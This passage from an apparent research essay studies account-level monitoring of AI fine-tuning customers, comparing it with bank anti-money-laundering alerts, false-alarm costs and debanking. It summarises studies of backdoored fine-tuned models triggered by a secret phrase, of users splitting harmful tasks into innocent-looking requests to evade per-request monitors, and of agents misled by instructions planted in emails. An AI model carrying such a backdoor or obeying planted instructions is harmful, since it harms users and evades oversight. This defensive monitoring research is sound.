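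The abusive models in the main test wrote normal code until a secret phrase appeared, then sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer caught 40 of the 47 abusive models (85%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). Because there were so many clean models, this false positive rate is much more certain than the one from Egler and colleagues. The true rate for models like these is probably between about 1% and 4.5%. But all 320 clean models learned the same kind of coding task, so they are more like 320 jobs from one customer than jobs from 320 different customers.

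The method found none of 48 abusive models made with a common kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The same reviewer caught 41 of those 48, and 46 of the original 47, using a simple comparison of the two models' outputs on the six example tasks. Nearly all the work used a model with 270 million parameters, and Bulut did not test the method against an opponent who knew about it.

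Other researchers are developing ways to compare a fine-tuned model with its original. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changes the scores a model gives possible next words in a fixed set of texts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which the weights changed and, separately, exaggerates differences between the two models' outputs. It is too early to say which approach is best. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers had never compared the methods that use weights with those that use activations. The leading examples of each looked for different behaviours and measured success differently, so their published scores are not comparable.

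### What a job reveals about an unknown customer

A job-level audit can expose abuse that changes the model's behavior, even without any information about the customer, if the data, the model's answers or its internal state show some sign of the change. This includes much of the abuse that per-item moderation misses.

The previous section's limit on detection, f + δ, also applies to whole jobs if δ measures how much abusive jobs differ from legitimate ones. δ can be close to 1 for jobs even when it is close to 0 for individual items, because small differences add up across a dataset and the models that abusive jobs produce may behave differently from those that legitimate jobs produce.

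A provider that only has to decide whether a model is safe to release does not need the audit to establish intent. By that standard, some of the auditing agent's high scores for legitimate models were partly justified. Egler and colleagues labelled models by the purpose of their training, so a real weakness found in a model trained without harmful intent could count as a false alarm. Before measuring false alarms, a provider should decide whether the audit is meant to detect unsafe models or malicious intent, because a flag can justify fixing a model without justifying an accusation against its owner.

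Some judgments depend on what the customer wants the model for. When Bulut changed only the brief, to say that the redirected web requests were intended, the reviewer flagged 1 of the 47 models instead of 40. That was correct, since a company may really be moving its systems to a new address. But Bulut assumed that the brief was accurate, because the team checking the model had written it. In a fine-tuning service, the customer being checked would write the brief, and an abuser could describe the suspicious behaviour as a requirement.

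A brief that the provider cannot check may still help catch careless abusers and accidental damage. To rely on it against a deliberate abuser, the provider would need independent reason to believe it, such as evidence that the customer owns the new web address.

Some other abuse leaves nothing for a job-level audit to detect. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model to write account-security emails in its house style, and a fraudster obtains the same emails and submits an identical job. Both models write polite, convincing messages that ask customers to confirm a payment, and neither has lost any safeguards or learned a secret signal. The jobs differ only in who submitted them, so δ between them is zero and any audit must flag both equally often, however good its tools are.

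## What does an account's history add?

A bank and a fraudster who submit identical fine-tuning jobs probably behave differently before and after training. The bank may have paid with the same company card for three years, and it will use its model to write to its own customers. The fraudster may have opened an account last week and have no known connection to the bank. The jobs contain none of this information, so only a monitor that records account history can use it.

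An account's history can also help when each piece of evidence is too weak to act on, just as counting flags across a whole job does.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a monitor gives every item a suspicion score. Scores for legitimate items follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and abuse raises the mean to 0.1. The two distributions overlap almost completely. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the provider has to set the threshold at 2.33, which catches about 1.3% of abusive items, compared with 1% if it flagged items at random.

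If the monitor averages 1,000 scores from one account and the scores are independent, their random variation mostly cancels out, and the standard deviation of the average is about 0.032. The shift of 0.1 is then about 3.2 standard deviations, so the monitor catches about 80% of abusive accounts at the same 1% false positive rate.

More generally, if a fraction p of an account's n items carry a shift of s, the detection rate is Φ(ps√n − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If only a tenth of the 1,000 items carry the shift, detection falls to about 2%. The monitor would need 100,000 items to get back to 80%.

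Averaging also works poorly when only a few items are very suspicious. Suppose abuse raises the scores of 10 items in 1,000 by 3 standard deviations each. A monitor that flags any account with at least five scores above 3 would catch about 83% of these accounts and wrongly flag about 1.2% of honest ones. At the same false positive rate, a monitor that uses the average would catch about 10%. The best way to pool evidence depends on whether abuse makes many items slightly odd or a few items very odd, which a provider may not know in advance.

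### When honest customers differ

These detection rates depend heavily on the scores being independent. Scores from an honest customer such as the crime novelist are not independent, and averaging more of them does not remove the difference between that customer and others.

Even small differences between honest customers can make abuse much harder to detect. Suppose these differences account for 1% of the variation in scores, so any two items from the same customer have a correlation of 0.01. Honest customers' long-run averages then have a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the shift that abuse causes. With 1,000 items per account, detection falls from 80% to about 9%, and more items would barely improve it. A provider that assumed the items were independent and kept its old threshold would flag about 24% of honest customers.

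Comparing customers with their own past removes much of this problem. If the monitor compares 1,000 honest items from a customer's past with 1,000 new ones, it can detect about 47% of customers who have turned to abuse, again at a 1% false positive rate. This may be why the compliance officers in the 2010 survey rated comparisons with a customer's past behaviour so highly. The method does not work on a customer who was abusive from the first day, because there is no honest period to compare against.

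Fine-tuning customers may run only a few jobs, but an audit of a job should provide much stronger evidence than a score for one example. If abuse raises audit scores by one standard deviation, a monitor that judges each job separately catches about 9% of abusive jobs, while one that averages five independent audits per account catches about 46% of abusive accounts. But an auditor that mistakes one protein dataset for false medical advice will probably make the same mistake with the customer's next four. If scores for the same customer's jobs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them catches only about 15% of abusive accounts.

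### Remembering the most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that keeps a record of what each user has asked. The harmful users in the test sent innocent-looking questions that together helped with a dangerous biology task. The harmless users sent similar questions, drawn from biology tasks that leading models readily help with.

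Single questions gave little away. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on them, and training it on a sample of the same kinds of question raised this to 0.76. The researchers then used the trained classifier to build a stateful monitor, which works in four steps:

1. The classifier scores each request for harm.
2. For each user, the monitor saves up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
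3. When the user sends a new request, a model reads the saved requests together, starting with the most suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

As an alternative, the researchers tried saving each user's latest requests. This worked when about half of the requests were harmful but failed when harmful requests were rare, because ordinary requests soon pushed them out of memory.

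The benefit of saving the worst requests depended on which model evaluated them. When the trained Llama Guard made the final decision, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at identifying how several requests were related.

The researchers also measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the monitors set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

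| Share of a harmful user's requests that were harmful | Precision, judging each request alone | Precision, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The paper's table has a column headed "FPR", but its values always equal one minus precision, so they are the share of flags that were false alarms. With one harmful request in 100, that share was 98.5% without memory and 87% with it. The monitor with memory was right about once in eight flags instead of once in 67. This is a large improvement, but the monitor is still far too inaccurate for closing accounts automatically.

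Some of the improvement probably comes from counting users instead of requests. When harmful requests become rarer, the share of users who are harmful need not fall, which would explain why precision with memory stays between 13% and 19% throughout the table. Banks gain in the same way when they judge accounts instead of transactions.

The researchers built each user's history by drawing requests at random from a pool, so the test included no one like the crime novelist. A biology lecturer could ask enough alarming questions in one term to fill a memory of 30 requests. However, the harmless questions in the test all concerned sensitive biology, so most real customers would be easier to clear of suspicion.

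The monitor also depends on the first classifier scoring harmful requests somewhat higher than ordinary ones. Otherwise, saving 30 requests out of 400 amounts to choosing at random, which keeps on average only 7.5% of the harmful ones, and the model that reads the saved requests together may have nothing to connect. Pooling across accounts has a similar weakness. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

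### Keeping an inventory

Another way to keep a user's history is to record what the AI has already given them. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found that AI models gave more help with harmful projects when users asked for the parts in separate sessions. They designed a monitor, also called Magnet, to put the parts back together.

Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project needs. After every session, a model records which of those components the AI's answers supplied. Magnet adds them to the user's inventory and flags the user when the inventory covers a large enough share of any project's list. It ignores the user's stated reasons, which are easy to invent. Ordinary sessions add nothing to the inventory, and neither does repeating a session.

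The researchers compared Magnet with a monitor that judged each session separately and with one that picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages, much as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. There were 336 test cases. The published percentages fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, which would give these counts:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
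| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet's inventory | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Most of the gain came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet detected five more attacks than the monitor that saved 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers flooded a user's history with copies of one session. Magnet's detection rate then stayed between 62% and 73%, while the other monitor's fell to 43%.

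Half of the test cases were attacks, so nearly all of Magnet's flags were right. Six false alarms in 168 is a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 were abusive, about 98% of the flags would be wrong.

An inventory also makes a flag easier to check, because the provider can list the components that the customer has obtained. But it can detect only projects that an expert has already broken down, and the study covered only two such projects. Because the inventory never shrinks, honest customers may look more suspicious the longer they stay. If an honest customer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining any given component in each session, they would have, on average, about 63% of the components after 1,000 sessions.

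### Flagging abuse at the right time

A monitor that accumulates evidence must determine when it has enough to raise a flag. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of monitors' flags on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, written largely by an AI model. For each harmful transcript, they marked a harm window, which begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. They counted a monitor's first flag as well timed only if it fell inside this window.

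The table gives results for tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests. The model Gemma 4 acted as the monitor in four ways. The false positive rate was at most 10%. The researchers chose the best threshold separately for each of the last two columns.

| What the monitor did | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
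| Read everything so far and judged the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Read everything so far and judged the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Picked out relevant quotes from everything so far and judged those | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Monitors that read the whole conversation were better at separating harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but even the best one timed its first flag well in only half of the harmful transcripts. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data.

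The harm an early flag does depends on how the provider responds. Interrupting a customer's work over a preparatory step would be a mistake if honest customers take the same step. A fine-tuning provider has more time to act, because it can audit the customer's next model more thoroughly before releasing it.

Most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tried as monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. The researchers count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An account-level monitor should still record them, for the same reason that Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases were useful evidence. One refused request may mean little, but *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for repeated attempts after refusals.

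The customer is not always to blame for a harmful action. In other transcripts, the agent received a malicious instruction through a tool, such as an email it had opened. Monitors that judged the agent's current action detected these cases very well (AUC 0.985), while those that judged the intent of the tasks did little better than guessing. The customer is the victim in these cases, so a provider that added every harmful action to the customer's record would penalize the wrong person.

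### Memory within one conversation

Monitors can also use memory on a much shorter timescale. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe reads Beam's activations at every token, or word fragment, and updates a running summary of 128 numbers, so each harm score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. The summary resets to zero at the start of each conversation.

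The researchers compared this probe with one without a running summary. With thresholds set to flag about 1% of harmless conversations, the probe with the summary caught 80.2% of harmful conversations and the one without it caught 75.7%. The summary helped more with finding the harmful passages, where the detection rates were 65.0% and 50.3% at similar false positive rates. The comparison understates the value of memory because both probes could use the information from earlier in the conversation that Beam's activations already carry.

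At a looser setting, aimed at flagging 5% of harmless conversations, the probe first alerted during the first harmful passage in 56% of harmful conversations. It alerted earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and missed the other 6%. The probe was late more often than early, unlike the Oxford monitors, though the two studies defined the right moment differently.

With 10,000 labelled passages for training, probes with and without memory performed about equally well. The advantage of memory appeared as the number of passages increased to about a million. No fine-tuning provider is likely to have a million labelled accounts, so a provider may do better with simple rules about an account's history, or with a general-purpose model that reads it, than with a classifier trained from scratch.

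### Accounts that providers have closed

AI companies already use account histories to stop abuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer systems at about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and its operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms.

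Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations and the authorities. The investigators also found patterns that no single request could show. At its peak, the group was making several requests per second, too fast for a human operator. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files.

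The case shows that an account's behaviour can expose abuse even when each request looks legitimate. It also shows the risk of waiting for evidence to build up, since a handful of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work, not in technical skill. If so, a monitor that reads one request at a time will miss much of what distinguishes the most dangerous users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

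OpenAI's cases also rely on information from outside the conversations, which a classifier that saw only prompts would not have had. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts that the company banned because their activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts that were developing malware to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

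Outside evidence is especially useful against scams, where the text itself may look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's, which many honest customers also want. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to influence operations, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

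Even a complete account history may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps.

These cases are good evidence that account-level monitoring can work, but they do not show how often it does. The companies chose which cases to publish, and the number of bans does not indicate how many honest customers they investigated or suspended.

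### What a fine-tuning account could show

All these tests and cases concern prompts and conversations. No published study appears to have tested a monitor on the histories of fine-tuning accounts. Egler and colleagues come closest, but they audit each job separately and leave monitoring of the finished models to future work.

A fine-tuning account would offer signals that an ordinary chat account lacks, though each has an innocent explanation too.

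| Signal | Why it could matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected upload, then a similar one | The customer may be learning what the checks allow | The provider asked the customer to fix the data and resubmit |
| Refused prompts, then training data on the same subject | The customer may want a model that will answer them | The customer is building a filter or does safety research |
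| Several jobs that share data or train the same model further | Harm may build up over jobs that each look acceptable | Most customers improve a model in stages |
| Repeated failures or narrow passes on safety tests | The customer may be retrying until a harmful model passes | Harmless training can weaken safeguards, and test scores vary |
| Prompts to the finished model that do not fit its training data | The stated purpose may have been false | The customer found a new use for the model |
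| Data that do not fit the account holder | The customer may be impersonating someone | The customer is a contractor |

The changes between a rejected upload and the customer's next one may be more informative than the rejection. Both honest and abusive customers will remove flagged examples before trying again, but the provider can compare what the two versions would teach. If the new version keeps the customer's legitimate task and drops the harmful content, the rejection has worked. If an audit finds that the new version would teach the same harmful behaviour in less obvious language, the rejected upload becomes strong evidence of intent.

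Later use can also change how a provider interprets a job. Suppose a customer says that a model will summarize contracts, and the training data and audit both look normal. If the customer then sends the model hundreds of prompts containing an odd phrase that appeared in a few training examples, the provider has reason to audit the job again and knows which phrase to test. The provider can connect the prompts to the training examples only if it has kept the training data or a useful summary.

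Suppose one account in 1,000 is abusive, and three signals are more common among abusive accounts than honest ones: suspicious resubmissions (5 times as common), refused prompts followed by related training data (10 times), and prompts that do not fit the training data (4 times). If the signals are independent within each group, an account with all three has about a one in six chance of being abusive. That would justify a closer look, but about five in six such customers would be honest.

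The true chance could be lower, because a single innocent cause can produce all three signals. A security company building a filter might ask the original model for harmful examples, have its first dataset rejected, and then test the finished model with prompts unlike anything it was trained on. The provider could learn more by asking what the company does than by adding a fourth signal of the same kind.

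## What do false alarms cost, and who pays?

Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year and checks them with a monitor as good as Egler and colleagues' best auditor, which flagged 56.2% of abusive jobs and 1% of legitimate ones. The results depend on how many jobs are abusive.

| | If 10 jobs are abusive | If 100 jobs are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive jobs flagged | 5.6 | 56 |
| Legitimate jobs flagged | 100 | 99 |
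| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 36% |
| False alarms for each abusive job caught | 18 | 1.8 |

Both base rates are assumptions, because providers have not published real ones. With ten abusive jobs, about 95% of flags are false alarms, the top of the range that people in banking often quote. About 175 of the 10,000 jobs would have to be abusive for half of the flags to be right.

The number of false alarms is just as uncertain. The auditor's trial was so small that the true figure could be from three to 540 a year.

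INFORMS recommends that banks divide their customers into similar groups, each with its own base rate. The two columns of the table could describe two groups at one provider, such as long-standing business customers and accounts opened last week. The provider would then be right to take a flag on a new account more seriously. But an honest newcomer would face more suspicion than an established company for the same job.

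### What banks spend on alerts

No reliable total exists for what American banks spend on monitoring. The vendor LexisNexis estimated that all financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada costs $61 billion a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In April 2026 the Treasury was still asking for comments on a survey of compliance costs, which it planned to try first on money services businesses (Orrick, *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs*, 2026).

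GAO provides more detailed figures from its study of 2018 costs at 11 banks of very different sizes. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but at these banks judging customers cost far more than applying a fixed rule. A cash report cost a bank between $3 and $12, while a suspicious activity report cost between about $300 and $18,000. On average, 83% of the spending on suspicious activity reports went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7% to completing and filing the reports.

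One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports. At GAO's estimate of $4,088 per report, the work cost about $37,000, or roughly $5 per alert, not counting software, so most alerts must have taken only a few minutes. Investigations take much longer. A second bank typically spent less than two hours on a structuring case, and a third spent about 80 hours on each of two cases of possible fraud against older customers.

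In the first column of the table, the provider would have about 106 flags to investigate. At an assumed $100 an hour, this would cost about $21,000 if each flag took two hours and about $840,000 if each took 80. If customers paid $120 per job, the average in Egler and colleagues' study, the provider would earn $1.2 million from the 10,000 jobs. It could easily afford the two-hour investigations but not the 80-hour ones.

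Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance, about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in GAO's sample compared with about 0.6% at the three largest. The banks generally did not try to recover the cost directly from customers, but they did limit access to some higher-risk products and services, so some customers lost service.

### Seizures of honest money

Some people suspected of structuring lost much more than a service, because the government could seize their money based on a pattern of deposits. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), examined a random sample of these seizures by IRS-CI from fiscal 2012 to 2014. TIGTA could tell whether the money was connected to crime in 278 cases, and in 252 of them (91%) it found no evidence of an illegal source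 or of any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. Most of these cases involved businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

IRS-CI established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

The head of IRS-CI replied that the law does not distinguish between structuring legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. Many of the seizures may therefore have been correct if the aim was to catch people who structure deposits. But the programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard about nine in ten were false alarms. A provider would face the same problem with a customer who breaks a usage rule while doing harmless work.

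The investigators also relied mainly on patterns of transactions to justify a seizure, and usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that IRS-CI had considered it. Agencies that took part in an investigation could ask for up to 80% of the forfeited money, which gave them a financial reason not to search thoroughly for innocent explanations.

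In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, barring exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures had already been declining, and they fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The law against structuring had not changed, but honest shopkeepers were safer because the IRS now needed more than a suspicious pattern before it took their money.

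### Crying wolf

Banks have their own reasons to report honest customers. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that the government later prosecutes as laundering, but pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

In the model, a share α of transactions is laundering. When the bank monitors a transaction, it sees a signal that is either high or low and is correct with probability δ. After a low signal, the chance that the transaction is laundering is

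β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ).

Each report costs the bank c. If the bank does not report a transaction that looks innocent, its expected fine is β₀IF, where β₀ is the chance that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering, and F is the fine. Once F is greater than c / (β₀I), reporting even innocent-looking transactions is cheaper for the bank than risking the fine.

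For example, suppose 1% of transactions are laundering, the signal is correct 90% of the time, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. The critical fine is then about $890,000. If the fine is lower, a bank that monitors will report only the transactions with a high signal, and about 8% of its reports will concern laundering. If the fine is higher, the bank will report every transaction, and only 1% of its reports will concern laundering, the same share the government would find by picking transactions at random.

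Takáts calls this crying wolf. The fine can also be too low, because a bank with little to lose will not bother to monitor. Between these extremes, the reports are informative. Takáts suggests keeping fines below the critical level or charging banks a fee for each report, so that false alarms cost them money. Less intuitively, the model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and a bank that stays silent is more likely to be fined.

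American data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines rose and banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering declined after 1999. This is weak evidence, because a few years of national figures are too little to separate the effect of fines from other influences on prosecutors.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can also improve reporting. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not only low-quality ones. This fits Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure helps but excessive pressure does harm, and suggests that pressure on the Italian banks had not become excessive.

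An AI provider mostly acts on its own flags, so it has less reason than a bank to produce worthless ones. But a similar imbalance can arise inside the company if managers blame the safety team for every abusive model it misses and never hear from the honest customers it turns away. The company could imitate Takáts's fee by compensating wrongly flagged customers from the safety team's budget. It should also ask for an explanation with each flag, because crying wolf does so much damage in Takáts's model when a bank cannot convey in a report how suspicious it was.

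### Closing the account instead

A bank can also avoid missing a launderer by dropping any customer who might be one. GAO surveyed banks that served money transmitters, which are businesses that send money for customers. Between 2014 and 2016, 40 of the 86 banks that responded had closed at least one such account for reasons related to money laundering. Some of these customers had failed to provide information, and others had become unprofitable because of compliance costs. In another survey, GAO estimated that about 80% of banks near the U.S. southwest border had closed accounts because of the risk of money laundering.

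These decisions can make sense for a bank even when it thinks the customer is probably honest. If an account earns the bank $200 a year, one long investigation will cost more than the account will ever bring in. The customer may lose the account without having done anything unusual. According to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*, a 2023 Treasury report called many such decisions "indiscriminate" and "overly broad" because banks had judged whole categories of customer.

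In 2023 Bryan Delaney, who owns a bar in New York and regularly deposits cash, found that his bank had closed his accounts and cancelled his credit cards. Reason's *How To Recover From Debanking* gives no sign that he had done anything wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* describes a small business owner in Spain and an imam in France who struggled to find out why their banks had closed their accounts. AlgorithmWatch and Agence France-Presse investigated how much automated alerts had contributed to these closures.

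It is much harder to say how many closures result from false alarms, and the recent American evidence is politically contested. The OCC (2025), which regulates national banks, found that the nine largest had restricted services to several lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including coal, firearms and tobacco, often out of concern for their own reputations. It mentions financial crime as a common reason only for restrictions on digital assets, so most of these restrictions had little to do with mistaken alerts.

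In October 2026 the OCC said the largest banks had "denied, debanked and discriminated against customers", according to Norman-Diamond and Mizell's *US regulator accuses nation's largest banks of debanking customers over political views* (2026). Experts saw political motives behind the findings, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump's fingerprints on OCC's 'debanking' report* (2026).

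In *Understanding Debanking*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2025) concluded that most account closures stem from government pressure, not political or religious bias. According to American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking*, Anthony argues that some of this pressure is indirect, because steep penalties under the Bank Secrecy Act lead banks to drop legal but complex customers. If Anthony is right, the incentive that Takáts described affects closures as well as reports.

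Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months. Experts attributed the closures to banks responding to the government's immigration policies. A whole group lost service, but the closures provide little evidence about the accuracy of the banks' software.

A fine-tuning provider could also turn away the kinds of customer it flags most often. At the assumed $100 an hour, a two-hour review costs $200, more than the $120 the average job brings in, so the provider would lose money on most jobs it flagged.

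### The customers most likely to pay

When a provider wrongly flags an item, the customer usually loses one training example out of thousands, though Ayala's organization needed the lines that Microsoft rejected. A wrong flag on a job delays a new model. A wrong flag on an account can stop a product that people already use, along with every other model the customer runs with that provider.

These errors will probably fall on some groups much more than others. Egler and colleagues' auditor gave high scores to some audits of legitimate models, including the one trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Suppose 200 of the provider's 10,000 jobs are in such languages and all 100 false alarms fall on them. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the provider has flagged half of the jobs in these languages. If it then stopped accepting these languages, it would repeat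 the banks' mistake of judging whole categories.

Not every high score was a mistake. The researchers acknowledge, for instance, that someone could use the model trained on insecure teaching code to obtain exploits.

Careful customers already worry about their accounts. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described checking all training prompts and user input with OpenAI's moderation tool. The model still produced violent or discriminatory text in about 1–2% of its answers. The developer used the same tool to block those answers before they reached users, but feared that generating them still put the account at risk. A reply said that moderating in good faith was enough.

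If that model gave 10,000 answers a day, 100 to 200 of them would be violations. A monitor that counted violations might rank this developer above an abuser who wanted only 20 harmful answers. It should at least account for how much a customer uses the model and whether the customer blocks the bad answers.

Safety researchers are harder to accommodate, because some of their work is identical to abuse. A perfect monitor would have flagged all eight abusive models that Egler and colleagues trained to test their auditor, and a provider that closed accounts automatically would have ended the study. The provider could approve researchers in advance, but someone would have to check each applicant and project. A student without a well-known employer would probably have more trouble getting approval than a researcher at a large laboratory.

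Small firms have similar disadvantages. They have run fewer jobs, so they have less history to support an innocent explanation. They may also depend on one product built on one provider's model. A deadline like OpenAI's usual seven days is harder for them to meet, because a two-person start-up may have to stop its other work to respond, while a large company can give the problem to its compliance staff.

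### Keeping records on everyone

Account-level monitoring also creates a risk for customers it never flags, because the provider has to keep records on all of them. Fine-tuning data can be more sensitive than a list of payments. A hospital's dataset may contain patient notes, and a law firm's may contain client contracts. The longer the provider stores this material, the more a thief or a dishonest employee could take.

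Governments may also want the records for other purposes. The OCC is investigating whether banks worked with federal law enforcement to monitor people whose transactions were commonly associated with certain political views, and then shared those people's private financial information. Its preliminary findings don't settle the question. An AI provider that keeps years of prompts and datasets could face similar requests, and not keeping the data is the surest protection.

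But deleting records quickly can hurt wrongly suspected customers, who may need a long history to clear themselves, as the garden centre did. If a provider keeps a harm score but deletes the prompts it was based on, an honest customer cannot show that the score was wrong.

A provider could keep short summaries of every job and full data only for jobs it has flagged. It would then store less sensitive material, but some mistakes would become permanent. If a summary repeated the auditor's mistake about the protein data, it would make the customer look worse for years, and no later reviewer could check it against the original data.

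### Review, milder responses and appeals

A provider can prevent many wrongful actions by having a person review each flag before acting on it. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the abusive jobs. With ten abusive jobs in 10,000, about ten honest customers and five abusive ones would remain flagged. Review would raise the share of correct flags from 5% to about a third, but most of the customers still flagged would be honest.

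This may be optimistic, because a reviewer who starts with the auditor's report may accept its mistakes. Review also takes reviewers' time, makes honest customers wait, and exposes their confidential data to the provider's staff.

The provider can reduce the remaining harm by choosing a milder response. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, H the harm that an action prevents if the customer is abusive, and C the cost to an honest customer. The action does more good than harm if

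pH > (1 − p)C.

When about 5% of flags are right, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent when the customer is abusive is at least about 18 times what it would cost an honest customer. If a week's delay would cost an honest customer $1,000, the delay would have to prevent at least $18,000 of harm by an abusive one. If closing the account would cost an honest customer $200,000, it would have to prevent about $3.6 million of harm. If withholding the model would prevent most of that harm anyway, the provider should count only the additional harm that closing the account would prevent.

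Milder responses let abusers keep their accounts longer. They may also tempt a provider to flag more customers, because a short delay seems harmless. If the provider in the example with ten abusive jobs accepted a 5% false positive rate instead of 1%, it would delay about 400 more honest jobs and catch, on average, 0.4 more abusive ones.

Appeals can correct some of the mistakes that reviewers miss, but many people with a good case never appeal, so a low number of appeals does not show that a provider's flags are accurate. TIGTA found that only one of the 252 structuring cases involving legally earned money reached a decision by a judge, and the owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in order to settle the civil case, which would discourage even an innocent owner from contesting the seizure.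 The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back, and had received 454 petitions by the time of the review.

A customer also needs to know what the provider suspects. American banks are allowed to explain account closures, and Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that they should have to. A detailed explanation from an AI provider could teach an abuser what the monitor looks for, but the provider could tell the customer which model or behaviour caused concern without revealing its thresholds or tests. Many honest customers could then respond, though some would still have to guess what the provider suspects.

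Even a successful appeal may come too late if the customer's product has been offline for a month. If the provider suspects only a new customization job, it can avoid this by letting the customer's existing models run during the appeal. If the suspect model is already in use, the provider must either interrupt a business that is probably honest or keep running a model that may be doing harm.

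## How do abusers adapt to account-level monitoring?

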